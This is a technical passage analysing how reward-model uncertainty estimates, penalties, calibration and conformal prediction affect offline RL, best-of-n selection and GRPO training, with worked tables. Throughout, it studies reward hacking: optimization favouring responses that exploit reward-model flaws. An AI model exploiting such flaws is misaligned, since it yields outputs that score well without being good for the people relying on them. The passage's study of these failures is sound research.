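The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate π's return by λ·ε(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount. If some policy has a true return of 8 and ε = 0.1, MOPO's policy has a true return of at least 6.2.

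This theorem shows that a valid bound leads to a good outcome, but not that a good outcome implies a valid bound. In practice, MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation predicted by any member of an ensemble. Yu, Thomas and colleagues concede that this choice has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ to the user. They also tested a penalty equal to the model's true prediction error, a control that few reward-model studies include. The table shows average returns for a simulated running animal on its original task and on jumping, a new task that requires unfamiliar movements.

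| Penalty | Running | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO's u | 6,406 | 4,017 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 |
| None | 6,409 | −981 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | 3,819 |

On the running task, penalizing with MOPO's u did not raise the average return, but penalizing with the true error did. This counts against the estimate, because the last row shows that a better one would have helped. On the jumping task, the penalty was vital, since returns varied enormously between runs without it and some of those runs must have collapsed. But MOPO's u beat the true error there by about 200 points, somewhat more than the standard deviation between runs, so fitting the error more closely was evidently not the only way to raise the return.

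### Fit to error and policy return

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six penalties both intrinsically and by their results. For the intrinsic test, they trained policies without a penalty, kept the five that exploited the learned model most, and replayed those policies' actions in the simulator. They then computed the rank correlation between each penalty and the true prediction error. To compare results, they searched automatically for the combination of penalty, λ, number of models and length of practice runs that gave the highest return on each of 12 datasets.

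| Penalty | Correlation, HalfCheetah | Correlation, Hopper | Datasets where the search chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.61 | 0.79 | 6 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.60 | 0.77 | 3 |
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0 |
| KL divergence of one member from the rest | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0 |

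A penalty's correlation with error separates the two worst penalties, which the search never chose, from the other four, but it is a poor guide to choosing among those four. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the search chose MOPO's penalty for two of the four datasets, although three other penalties had higher correlations. Ensemble variance never did well on Hopper, but its square root, the standard deviation, did. The two rank cases almost identically, but variance rises much more steeply for the most uncertain ones. On HalfCheetah, the running animal, variance was the better choice. Lu and colleagues conclude that the shape of a penalty's distribution may matter as much as its calibration.

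The other settings mattered even more. MOPO with its usual settings averaged 34.2, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. A single new setup for all datasets averaged 49.0. It used longer practice runs and the ensemble standard deviation, and it adjusted λ automatically to keep the average penalty λu near 1, which doesn't require knowing the true returns. Tuning every setting for each dataset raised the average to 65.2. On one Hopper dataset, u would have seemed nearly worthless at the usual settings, where the score was 24.9, but the same formula for u scored 105.8 after the search raised λ to 39 and practice runs to 43 steps.

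Comparisons between published methods are even harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues list differences between the papers and the code for MOPO and another method, MOReL. One is that MOReL's code omits a penalty state that is central to its theory. They say it is unclear whether MOReL's advantage comes from its form of pessimism.

### When the estimate is perfect and the policy fails

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left everything else the same. This removed the model's error, so every uncertainty penalty of this kind became zero, which is the correct value. If penalties had worked by countering model error, performance should have stayed high. Instead, the leading method's score on a walking task fell from 115.2 to 7.7.

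The short practice runs cause the problem. Some states appear only at the last step of a run, so the agent uses their estimated values to update earlier states but never corrects those estimates. The agent then learns to head for any of these states that it overrates. In a small test environment, these states made up only 0.4% of those encountered, and supplying their correct values fixed the problem. Such states tend to lie far from the recorded data, where the usual penalties are larger, so the penalties had been suppressing the problem by accident.

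The earlier successes thus did depend on u, and u was correlated with model error. A shuffled penalty would not have exposed the mistake; that took an experiment with no model error. Sims and colleagues add that the learned models on these benchmarks are very accurate, and that model error may matter more elsewhere.

Later work supports their account. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty and used ensemble disagreement to decide when to end a practice run. Their runs routinely lasted 64 to 512 steps, so the uncorrected values at the end counted for less. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods.

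### An experiment that separates the explanations

A reward-model study could combine these controls at moderate cost with best-of-n, because it can store the candidate responses and score them again under each rule. It would train five reward models on labels from a gold model, draw several hundred responses to each prompt, and fix λ on separate prompts. The main comparison is between the ensemble mean and the mean minus λu. The other comparisons show where any gain comes from:

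| Possible cause of the gain | Control | Result if this cause is the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Ensemble mean at equal cost | The mean does as well as the penalized score |
| Weaker optimization | Shuffled u; the mean with fewer candidates | One of these does as well as the penalized score |
| Length | Penalty predicted from length | It does as well as u |
| Quality | Selection by lowest u alone; u on underrated responses | Lowest u beats a random choice, and u is small for underrated responses |
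| Tuning of λ | New prompts with λ fixed | The gain disappears |
| Errors shared with the gold model | Independent judge | The gain appears only in gold reward |
| u tracks error | All of the above | The penalized score beats every control, and u is large for underrated responses too |

Two further runs would help to interpret a failure. The first replaces u with the true gap between proxy and gold reward, as MOPO's control did. If even this penalty brings no gain, the experiment gives no reason to blame u. The second applies to reinforcement learning, where the study would repeat the main comparison at matched KL divergence. This run trains a policy on the gold reward itself, as Sims and colleagues trained theirs on the true simulator. If gold reward still collapses, the training procedure has a fault that no estimate of reward error should be expected to fix.

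The study also needs enough prompts. Suppose the two rules' picks are judged against checkable answers, and exactly one rule picks a correct answer on 10% of prompts. Measuring the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point at 95% confidence then takes about 3,800 prompts. With 200 prompts, the margin is more than four points, which is too wide to distinguish a useless u from one with the modest gains most ensemble penalties have shown.

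## When wrong intervals still lead to good decisions

An uncertainty estimate u with badly wrong intervals can lead to the same decisions as a calibrated one. Most decisions depend on comparing responses, and many errors in u cancel in the comparison. Which errors cancel depends on the procedure, so the same u may be good enough for best-of-n but useless for deciding when to ask a human.

### Errors that cancel

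Let μ(x,y) be the mean score of a response and u(x,y) its estimated standard deviation. Suppose every u is wrong by the same factor c. If the developer divides λ by c, the penalized score is

μ − (λ/c)·(c·u) = μ − λu,

so every response has the score it would have had with the correct u. A variance penalty needs λ/c² instead. A researcher who tries many values of λ and keeps the best will therefore measure the same gold reward for u and for c·u, as long as the values cover a wide enough range. Lu and colleagues took this into account when they compared penalties for offline reinforcement learning. They judged each penalty by its correlation with error, which ignores scale, partly because the algorithms multiply the penalty by λ anyway.

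A constant k(x) added to u for every response to prompt x also cancels:

μ − λ(u + k(x)) = (μ − λu) − λk(x).

All responses to the prompt lose the same amount, so best-of-n keeps the same one. For reinforcement learning the argument takes one more step. The policy that maximizes the expected score r minus τ times the KL divergence is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/τ).

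*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and e^(r/τ) as the evidence. Subtracting λk(x) from every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(−λk(x)/τ), which leaves π* unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a lemma that any two rewards differing only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. The paper adds that without a suitable term of this kind, the gradient estimates may vary so much in practice that training becomes unstable. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and removes the constant by subtracting the group's mean score from each score. It then divides by the group's standard deviation.

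The constant cancels only if it is added to the quantity that the penalty uses. If annotator noise adds 1 to the variance of every response to a prompt, a variance penalty with weight λ lowers every score by another λ, which doesn't change their order. But standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.3 become 1.41 and 1.04, so a standard-deviation penalty separates the two responses only about half as much (a difference of 0.37 instead of 0.7, before weighting).

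Choosing the most uncertain comparison to label, or the hundred most uncertain, depends only on how u ranks the comparisons, so any increasing function of u gives the same choice. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) illustrates this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a fixed number before converting them to probabilities. Dividing by 2 turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.81 and one of 0.73 into 0.62. The calibration error changes, but the second prediction is still the less certain one. A penalty depends on the size of u as well as the ranking. Squaring u preserves the ranking but changes how much uncertainty counts against a high score.

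### Three responses and a fivefold error

Suppose a reward model assigns three responses the means and standard deviations below, and these standard deviations are correct. The last two columns show what happens when the developer's estimates of the standard deviations are one-fifth of the correct values.

| Response | μ | u | Correct u, λ = 1 | u/5, λ = 1 | u/5, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
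| First | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.30 |
| Third | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

With the correct u, the second response wins. It is also the best choice under the penalty test's model of independent normal noise. If true quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the three responses have expected qualities of 1.0, 1.47 and 0.99. With the small u, the first response wins at λ = 1, but the second wins again at λ = 5.

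The small u would fail an intrinsic test. If errors are normal, a nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 estimated standard deviations to either side of μ. That is only 0.39 true standard deviations, so the interval contains the true reward about 30% of the time. On the penalty test with λ tuned, the small u would get the same result as the correct estimate.

The example also shows how wrong the scale of u can be before a developer with a fixed λ chooses differently. With the correct u, the second response wins for every λ between 0.57 and 3. With the small u, it wins between 2.9 and 15. The ranges barely overlap, so only a developer who happened to fix λ between 2.9 and 3 would choose the second response in both cases. Errors in scale should matter less when results are similar across values of λ, as Coste and colleagues found for best-of-n. If gold reward hardly changes as λ goes from 0.1 to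 1, then at λ = 1 an estimate of u that is ten times too small would do hardly any harm. Such an experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the intervals are right.

### A weight that comes from theory

A developer without gold labels can't tune λ and needs some other reason to choose a value. The formula of Hahami and colleagues supplies one. It gives the effective reward r̃, the lowest total that their adversary can reach by replacing p, the believed reward distribution, with Q:

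r̃ = min_Q { E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To find it, let C = E_p[e^(−r/τ)] and let Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/τ) / C, which is p with probability shifted toward low rewards. Writing out KL(Q ‖ Q*) shows that for every Q

E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p) = τ · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − τ · log C.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The minimum is therefore at Q = Q*, which gives

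r̃ = −τ · log E_p[e^(−r/τ)].

If p is normal, the expectation is exp(−μ/τ + u²/(2τ²)) and the effective reward is

r̃ = μ − u²/(2τ).

For other distributions, this is only the start of a series. The next term is κ₃/(6τ²), where κ₃ is the third central moment. It is negative if p has a long tail of low rewards. As τ grows, every term after μ goes to zero, so the effective reward approaches the mean.

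The opposite limit is easiest to see for an ensemble of K scores. Taking the lowest score r_min out of the average gives

r̃ = r_min − τ · log[ (1/K) Σ e^(−(r_k − r_min)/τ) ].

The sum lies between 1 and K, so r̃ lies between r_min and r_min + τ · log K. As τ shrinks to zero, r̃ approaches r_min.

The normal formula fixes λ at 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.5, λ is 1 and the three responses score 1.0, 1.51 and 0.99, so the second wins. If u is five times too small, they score 1.96, 1.60 and 1.00, and the first wins. The variance penalty would need λ = 25 to correct this, but the formula fixes λ at 1, which is why Hahami and colleagues call calibration essential here. The developer could raise λ to 25 by lowering τ to 0.02, but if the same τ also holds the policy close to its starting point, that restraint becomes 25 times weaker.

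A freely chosen λ may absorb miscalibration, but the tuned weight does not reveal the size of the error. The weight may also reflect how pessimistic the developer wants to be, because the adversary's τ can differ from the policy's by a factor that expresses this preference. Tuning determines only the combined effect of miscalibration and pessimism. If theory gives 1 and tuning gives 25, u may be five times too small, or u may be right and this reward model may call for much more pessimism.

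Outside the normal case, adjusting τ may not even undo a uniform error. If every deviation from the mean is c times too large, multiplying τ by c makes the penalty c times the correct value, so the developer needs a second correction.

Even correct intervals don't determine whether uncertainty should raise or lower a response's score. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula by averaging over the reward distribution p without an adversary. When p is normal, the formula gives μ + u²/(2τ), which raises the scores of uncertain responses. Penalizing uncertainty is justified only if optimization exploits reward errors, and interval coverage cannot confirm that it does.

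To improve calibration, they recommend training on graded preferences with the Brier score, because ordinary training treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. This should help with preference probabilities but may not fix u, since Gleave and Irving's ensembles had well-calibrated probabilities and still disagreed in the wrong places.

### Procedures without a free weight

Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score in the ensemble, so there is no λ to adjust. Coste and colleagues consider this a major advantage, and it is one for a developer without gold labels. But it also means the developer can't change the strength of the penalty. With five members and normally distributed scores, the minimum is on average 1.16u below the mean, which is like setting λ to 1.16. In the example, the second response has the highest average minimum, at 1.25. If the members' scores are five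 times too close together, the first response has the highest, at 1.77. Selecting the second response would then require a λ of at least 2.9, and the average minimum falls that far below the mean only with nearly 300 members. The developer could instead multiply each member's deviation from the mean before taking the minimum, but that multiplier would need tuning, just as λ does.

In Thompson sampling, the size of u determines how often the learner tries an option that looks worse. With the correct u, a draw for the second response beats a draw for the first 35% of the time. If u is five times too small, this happens 3% of the time, even though the three uncertainties stay in the same order.

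*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) simulates how wrong uncertainty affects a learner choosing between two options with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The learner initially estimated these averages at 0.1 and 0.9, so it started out favoring the wrong option. One version multiplied the standard deviations of the learner's beliefs by 4.5 at every step, and another multiplied them by 0.3. Over 1,000 simulations of 100 choices each, both versions lost more reward than exact Thompson sampling. When its beliefs were too wide, the learner kept trying the worse option, and when they were too narrow, it settled on that option. Phan and colleagues also prove that even a small error, if it persists, can make the total loss grow in proportion to the number of choices. For some kinds of error, making an occasional random choice prevents this.

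The best scale of uncertainty for Thompson sampling need not be the calibrated one. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on d features. Earlier proofs of good performance assumed beliefs widened by an extra factor. Jaiswal and colleagues obtain the same effect by giving each observation a weight α below 1. With α proportional to 1/d, the loss over T choices is at most of order d^(3/2) · √T · log T, whereas their general bound for a fixed α grows exponentially with d. This weight multiplies the variance by roughly d, so with 100 features the standard deviations are about ten times their calibrated size. These are upper bounds on the loss, so they don't show that calibrated beliefs would do badly in a typical problem.

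An acquisition rule based on information gain uses only the ranking of its final values, but an error in the size of the reward differences can change that ranking. In an ensemble whose members fall into two equal groups, the groups might predict log-odds of 1 and −1 for one comparison (probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27) and 5 and 1 for another (0.99 and 0.73). The first comparison has the larger information gain, 0.16 bits against 0.13. Tripling each prediction's deviation from the comparison's average log-odds changes the predictions to 3 and −3 for the first comparison and 9 and −3 for the second. The gains become 0.72 and 0.86 bits, so the second comparison now ranks first. Ranking by the variance of the probabilities reverses in the same way.

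Pan and colleagues' method also depends on the absolute width of its intervals. In their example of GRPO, a long reply full of buzzwords receives an unreliable score of 20. This raises the group's average to 9, so training discourages a good reply with a score of 8. To prevent this, they treat interval width as the noise in each score, split the variance of the group's scores into signal and noise, and give noisy responses less weight. Adding a constant to every score in the group has no effect, but multiplying the widths by a factor does, because the method compares the widths with the variance of the scores. If the widths are five times too small, the method treats almost all the variation as real differences in quality and behaves much like ordinary GRPO.

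### Thresholds and weights in new settings

Developers can also use u to decide which cases need a better judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send pairs of responses to a slower and stronger language model when the reward model is unsure. On reward-model benchmarks, this worked significantly better than sending random pairs at the same cost. If a developer keeps to a budget by always sending the most uncertain tenth of pairs, only their ranking by u matters. But if the rule is to send every pair with u above 0.25, the scale of u matters too. In the example, two of the three responses exceed that threshold with the correct u, but none does when u is five times too small.

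A calibrated model lets us derive the threshold from the penalties for being unsure and for being wrong. *Local Calibration* (2021) considers a classifier that may answer or reply "unsure". If the penalty is a for being unsure and w for a wrong answer, the best rule for a calibrated model is to answer only when confidence is above 1 − a/w. With penalties of 1 and 10, the threshold is 0.9. Suppose the model is overconfident and only 80% of its answers at a confidence of 0.95 are right. These answers have an average penalty of 2, twice the penalty for being unsure, but the rule accepts them all. Labelled cases would show that the threshold has to be higher, and raising it works as well as recalibrating the model if confidence still ranks the cases correctly.

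Such a threshold may fail elsewhere even when the ranking holds up. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested fast judge models that output a probability without writing any text, and passed their low-confidence cases to Claude Opus 5.5. For each benchmark, Subramanian set the confidence threshold on 30% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The confidence of one small judge, Kev-4B, separated right from wrong verdicts best on RewardBench 2 (AUROC 0.81), where the task is to pick the best of four answers. But the threshold failed on this benchmark. It sent only 16% of cases to the stronger judge, and accuracy was 17 points short. Subramanian attributes this to the 78 cases used to set the threshold, which happened to be easier than the others. Thresholds from the other benchmarks would have sent between 33% and 100% of cases to the stronger judge.

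Better calibration did not prevent the problem. Another judge, Jev 1.14, had the study's lowest calibration error on comparisons between two answers. Its threshold worked well on LLMBar, a test of instruction following, where passing a tenth of the cases to Opus gave 90.7% accuracy, against 91.7% for Opus alone. On RewardBench 2, the same procedure passed no cases to Opus. Subramanian concludes that setting the threshold still takes a few hundred labelled cases from the new setting.

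Penalty weights transfer no more reliably. The search by Lu and colleagues chose the ensemble standard deviation for six datasets, and the best λ for these ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. For Hopper alone, the values were 4.46 and 37.28. The search also varied other settings, so the scale of u accounts for only part of the spread. The right λ can depend on the size of the ensemble, because penalties that take a maximum over the members tend to grow as members are added, while the standard deviation stays much more stable.

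One remedy, the automatic rule of Lu and colleagues, needs no gold labels. It keeps the average of λu near 1, which cancels any uniform error in u. If u is five times too small, λ becomes five times as large. But the rule also cancels real differences, so if the reward model is five times as uncertain about medical questions as about recipes, separate runs on the two topics get nearly the same average penalty.

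### Errors that no single weight corrects

A tuned λ can correct a uniform error, but the error may differ between prompts. Suppose u is correct for half the prompts and five times too small for the other half, and every prompt has the same three responses as in the example. At λ = 1, the second response wins only in the first half. At λ = 5, it wins only in the second half, because the penalty in the first half is so strong that the third response wins there. With λ between 2.9 and 3, the second response wins in both halves. If u is six times too small in the second half, no value of λ makes it win in both.

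Errors that differ between responses to the same prompt are worse. Suppose u is five times too small for the first response only, perhaps because all ensemble members make the same mistake about it. The first response now has a mean of 2.0 and a u of 0.2, against 1.6 and 0.3 for the second. With a higher mean and lower uncertainty, it beats the second at every λ. If λ is raised beyond 10, the third response wins instead, so the second response, which is the best, is never chosen.

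Optimization tends to produce errors of this kind because, among responses with equal μ and equal true uncertainty, the penalized score favors those whose u is too small. A policy trained on that score will therefore drift toward responses that the ensemble agrees on for the wrong reasons, such as the lists that all members rewarded in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

The invented curve from the warning test shows what happens if the error grows during training. The gap between proxy and gold reward on that curve is 0.5·d + 0.25·d², where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose u captures only the first term, so u = 0.5·d. Then u is nearly right at the beginning, but covers two thirds of the gap at d = 1 and one third at d = 4. A developer collects gold labels at d = 1 and sets λ to 1.5, which makes the penalized score equal to gold reward at that point.

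| d | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap | u | Proxy − 1.5u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 2.0 | 3.00 |

The penalized score keeps rising after gold reward has peaked at d = 2. No other λ would help, because the penalized score is (1.5 − 0.5λ)·d, which always rises with d if λ is below 3 and always falls if λ is above 3. Only a KL penalty or early stopping could keep the policy near the peak. If u had been half the gap between proxy and gold reward throughout, λ = 2 would have reproduced the gold curve exactly.

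### What tuning recovers

Tuning λ on gold reward is a form of recalibration that multiplies every u by a single factor, chosen with labelled data to give the highest gold reward. Ordinary recalibration of intervals can also use a single factor, but it chooses q so that 95% of held-out errors fall inside μ ± q·u. For the estimate that is five times too small, q is 9.8 instead of 1.96.

Because the targets differ, a good λ does not yield good intervals. In the example, every λ from 2.9 to 15 leads to the same choice, so we can't tell from gold reward which of these values matches the true spread. More prompts would narrow the range, but the best value would still combine the error in u with the degree of pessimism that suits the reward model, the prompts and the strength of optimization, so it recalibrates u for only one task. A developer who switches to a larger reward model, adds a new kind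 of prompt or trains for twice as long needs new gold labels to find out whether the old λ still works.

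## Estimates with correct coverage that do not help

A reward model's uncertainty intervals can contain the true reward exactly as often as they should and still not help with choosing a response or a question for annotators. Coverage is an average over cases, but these choices depend on differences between cases. Optimization also favors the cases that the average represents worst.

### The same width for every response

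A developer with gold rewards for a held-out set of responses can find the distance q within which 95% of the proxy's errors fall, and attach the interval r ± q to every response. On new responses from the same source, marginal coverage is then 95%. But the penalty λq is the same for every response, so it changes neither the choice in best-of-n nor the optimal policy in reinforcement learning. A rule that labels the most uncertain responses first cannot rank them, because all have the same uncertainty, and a threshold on u sends either every case to a stronger judge or none.

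The harm from using a constant width depends on how much the spread of the errors varies between responses. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the ordinary 90% of responses and 3 for the unusual 10%. A constant half-width of q = 2 gives marginal coverage of about 95%, and nearly all the misses are among the unusual responses. If an unusual response scores 3 and an ordinary one scores 2, the constant penalty lowers both scores equally, so the unusual response stays ahead at every λ. A penalty based on the correct standard deviations, with λ = 1, reduces the unusual response's score to 0 and the ordinary one's to 1.5. If errors had the same spread everywhere, marginal coverage could also be 95%, but constant widths would be right and no better estimate of the spread could improve the choice.

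Conditional coverage would rule out the constant width in this example, but it doesn't guarantee a useful estimate either. On a rating scale from 0 to 10, a program could return the whole scale with probability 0.95 and an empty interval otherwise. These intervals would cover each response's true reward 95% of the time but contain no information about it.

### How conformal prediction sets the width

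The constant-width interval is the simplest product of conformal prediction. With 99 labelled calibration cases and a target of 95%, the procedure is:

1. Compute the absolute error |R − r| of the reward model on each calibration case.
2. Sort the errors and let q be the 95th smallest. In general, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, for n cases and a tolerated miss rate α.
3. Give each new response the interval r ± q.

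If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The error falls within q if it takes one of the first 95 places, so coverage is 95% however bad the reward model is, although a worse model makes q larger.

Pan and colleagues get intervals of varying width by changing how they measure error. Their reward model predicts a set of quantiles that divide the range of possible ratings into K bins of equal probability. For each calibration response, they start with the narrowest bin, then take the narrowest block of two neighboring bins, then three, and so on, until the block contains the actual rating. They record the number of bins in that block. They sort these counts as in step 2, and every new response gets the narrowest block with the resulting number of bins. If that number is 9, a response with bins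 0.1 wide gets an interval 0.9 wide, and one with bins 0.5 wide gets an interval 4.5 wide.

The table gives the mean squared prediction error of several methods on the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The conformal methods target 90% coverage.

| How the half was chosen | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
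| Basic conformal prediction | 0.544 | 1.345 | 0.159 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Conformal prediction with quantiles | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.147 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Basic conformal prediction normally gives constant interval widths, so it should do about as well as chance, and it does only slightly better. The ensemble has no coverage guarantee but does far better on all three datasets. Some of these differences may come from the predictions themselves, since the methods don't all predict rewards the same way. Still, three of the rows have the same coverage guarantee, and their errors on UltraFeedback range from 0.383 to 1.345.

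In the abstract, Pan and colleagues also promise less reward hacking and better alignment than standard GRPO. They don't test this in their experiments, and they report neither measured coverage nor the quality of a trained policy. They leave a broader evaluation of reinforcement learning to future work.

Correct coverage may not be enough for their training method. It converts each interval's width into a noise variance v and multiplies a response's advantage, the signal that encourages or discourages it, by s²/(s² + v), where s² is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. If a group's intervals all have the same width, every response gets the same multiplier, and Pan and colleagues note that the method then reduces to standard GRPO. They also set v = (width/1.645)² for 90% intervals, but a normal distribution's 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to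 each side of the mean, so v would be four times too large even with perfect coverage.

The paper's own example shows another weakness. Standard GRPO gives the buzzword-filled reply an advantage of +1.66 and the good reply −0.15. If v is 100 for the buzzword-filled reply and 1 for the other three in the group, the advantages become +0.40 and −0.22. Training now encourages the bad reply much less, but it discourages the good one slightly more, because the method still subtracts the ordinary group mean, which the bad reply has inflated.

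### Coverage of the chosen response

Best-of-n sampling can sharply reduce coverage even when the language model doesn't change. Suppose 1 response in 100 exploits a flaw in the reward model, and the intervals contain the true reward for every response except the exploits. Marginal coverage is then 99%. If exploits always score highest, the chosen response is an exploit whenever at least one of the n samples is, so coverage of the chosen response is 0.99ⁿ.

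| Responses drawn (n) | Chance that the sample contains an exploit | Coverage of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

A penalty could still help if u is larger for exploits than for other responses, even though the exploits' intervals miss the true reward. The 99% coverage does not show whether u is larger for exploits.

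A developer could require coverage high enough to hold after selection. The chance that at least one of n intervals misses is at most n times the miss rate, so a miss rate of 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000, would ensure 95% coverage for the best of 500. Conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 labelled cases to achieve that rate. In the example, the intervals would also have to be wide enough to cover nearly all exploits. If their width is constant, they would again leave every choice unchanged.

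Selection can also lead to overestimates when there are no exploits. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high, because a positive error makes an option more likely to be chosen. With three equally good options and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. This gap shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than the original article suggested. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected a mistake in their simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the average gap is 0.54 rather than 0.22, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

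With the same errors, each estimate ± 1.96 contains the true value 95% of the time. When the options are equally good, the interval around the highest estimate contains the true value 93% of the time with three options, 47% with 30 and almost never with 500.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much a winner's measured advantage overstates its true one when there is no error common to all candidates:

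(1 − h²) · s · κ.

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, about 3.04 for n = 500. With the gold variance of 2 and noise variance of 1 from the warning test, h² is two thirds and s is 1.73. The candidate with the highest measured value out of 500 then appears 5.3 points better than average, but 1.8 of those points are due to noise and only 3.5 are real.

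Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayes' rule, like the correction for noisy scores in the penalty test. An interval that is correct given all the scores stays correct after selection by those scores, because the selection adds no information. However, if every option has the same prior and the same noise, the adjustment doesn't change their order, so the developer gets a calibrated forecast of the winner's quality but picks the same winner. The choice improves only if the noise differs between options and the uncertainty estimate is higher where the noise is larger.

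The adjustment also requires a correct model of the errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on historical data with randomly assigned treatments. Treatments range from 0 to 1, and the model's predictions rise linearly with the treatment, so optimization picks treatment 1, where the actual outcome is zero. Splitting the sample does not remove the error. The model is wrong about treatments that are rare in the data, and a reward model may be wrong about exploits in the same way.

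Calibrating on selected cases is a more direct repair. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage may be far below the nominal rate for cases singled out as interesting, and computes the threshold only from other selected cases. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines the corresponding target, coverage conditional on a case being selected. For best-of-500, a developer would draw 500 responses to each calibration prompt, have people rate only the winners, and set q from the winners' errors. In the example, almost all winners are exploits, so q would be very large. That is a good reason to stop using best-of-500 with this reward model, but it doesn't identify a better response among the 500. The calibration also applies to only one selection rule, because changing λ or n changes which responses win.

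### After the policy has moved

Calibration is harder in reinforcement learning because the policy that writes the responses changes throughout training. Pan and colleagues prove marginal coverage assuming that a response from the policy is exchangeable with the calibration cases. They take those cases from the training split of an existing dataset and calibrate once, before reinforcement learning starts. The assumption becomes less plausible with every policy update, and it may fail at the first step if other language models wrote the responses in the dataset.

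Conditional coverage for every response would survive such a shift, provided that people still rated the same response the same way. But the paper guarantees nearly correct coverage only outside a set of responses whose probability under the calibration distribution shrinks to zero as the calibration data grow. An optimizer can concentrate on this set. Best-of-n sampling, for instance, can make a type of response up to n times as common, so a set with a probability of 1% could account for nearly all the winners when n is 500. Quantile training also doesn't force the bins to widen for a kind of response that the training data lack.

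If the calibration cases come from the starting policy, developers can correct for the shift by weighting each case by π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the ratio of its probabilities under the new and starting policies. Suppose exploits make up 1% of the starting policy's responses and 99% of the trained policy's. An exploit then gets a weight of 99 and any other response about 0.01. A set of 200 calibration cases would contain about two exploits, which would have 99% of the total weight, so the interval would depend almost entirely on two ratings. The set also has a 13% chance of containing no exploits.

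The coverage guarantee from weighting holds for a policy fixed in advance. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that using the resulting intervals to choose a policy makes the policy depend on the calibration data, so the guarantee no longer holds. If we estimate the risk of many policies and choose the most aggressive one that looks safe, we tend to pick one whose risk was underestimated by chance, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse.

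Their solution controls the policy directly by capping how many times more likely the new policy can make any response than a safe policy does. It raises the cap only as far as the estimated rate of harm stays within a chosen tolerance at that cap and every lower one. It enforces the cap through rejection sampling, which discards some of the new policy's proposals. The guarantee applies to a loss such as the rate of false medical claims, so the method needs labels for that loss on the safe policy's outputs, but it doesn't need an uncertainty estimate for each response.

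*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) instead recalibrates during training, on fresh answers from the current policy. It uses conformal prediction to decide how many answers to sample for each problem, and cuts the number by 49% to 70% at matched accuracy. Its coverage theorem still assumes a fixed policy, so it applies at each recalibration but not to the updates in between. Recalibration is quick because a program checks the answers to the mathematics, science and coding problems. If people rated the answers, at the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assume, each new calibration set of 200 would take nearly 17 hours.

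### Predictions about one label and about several

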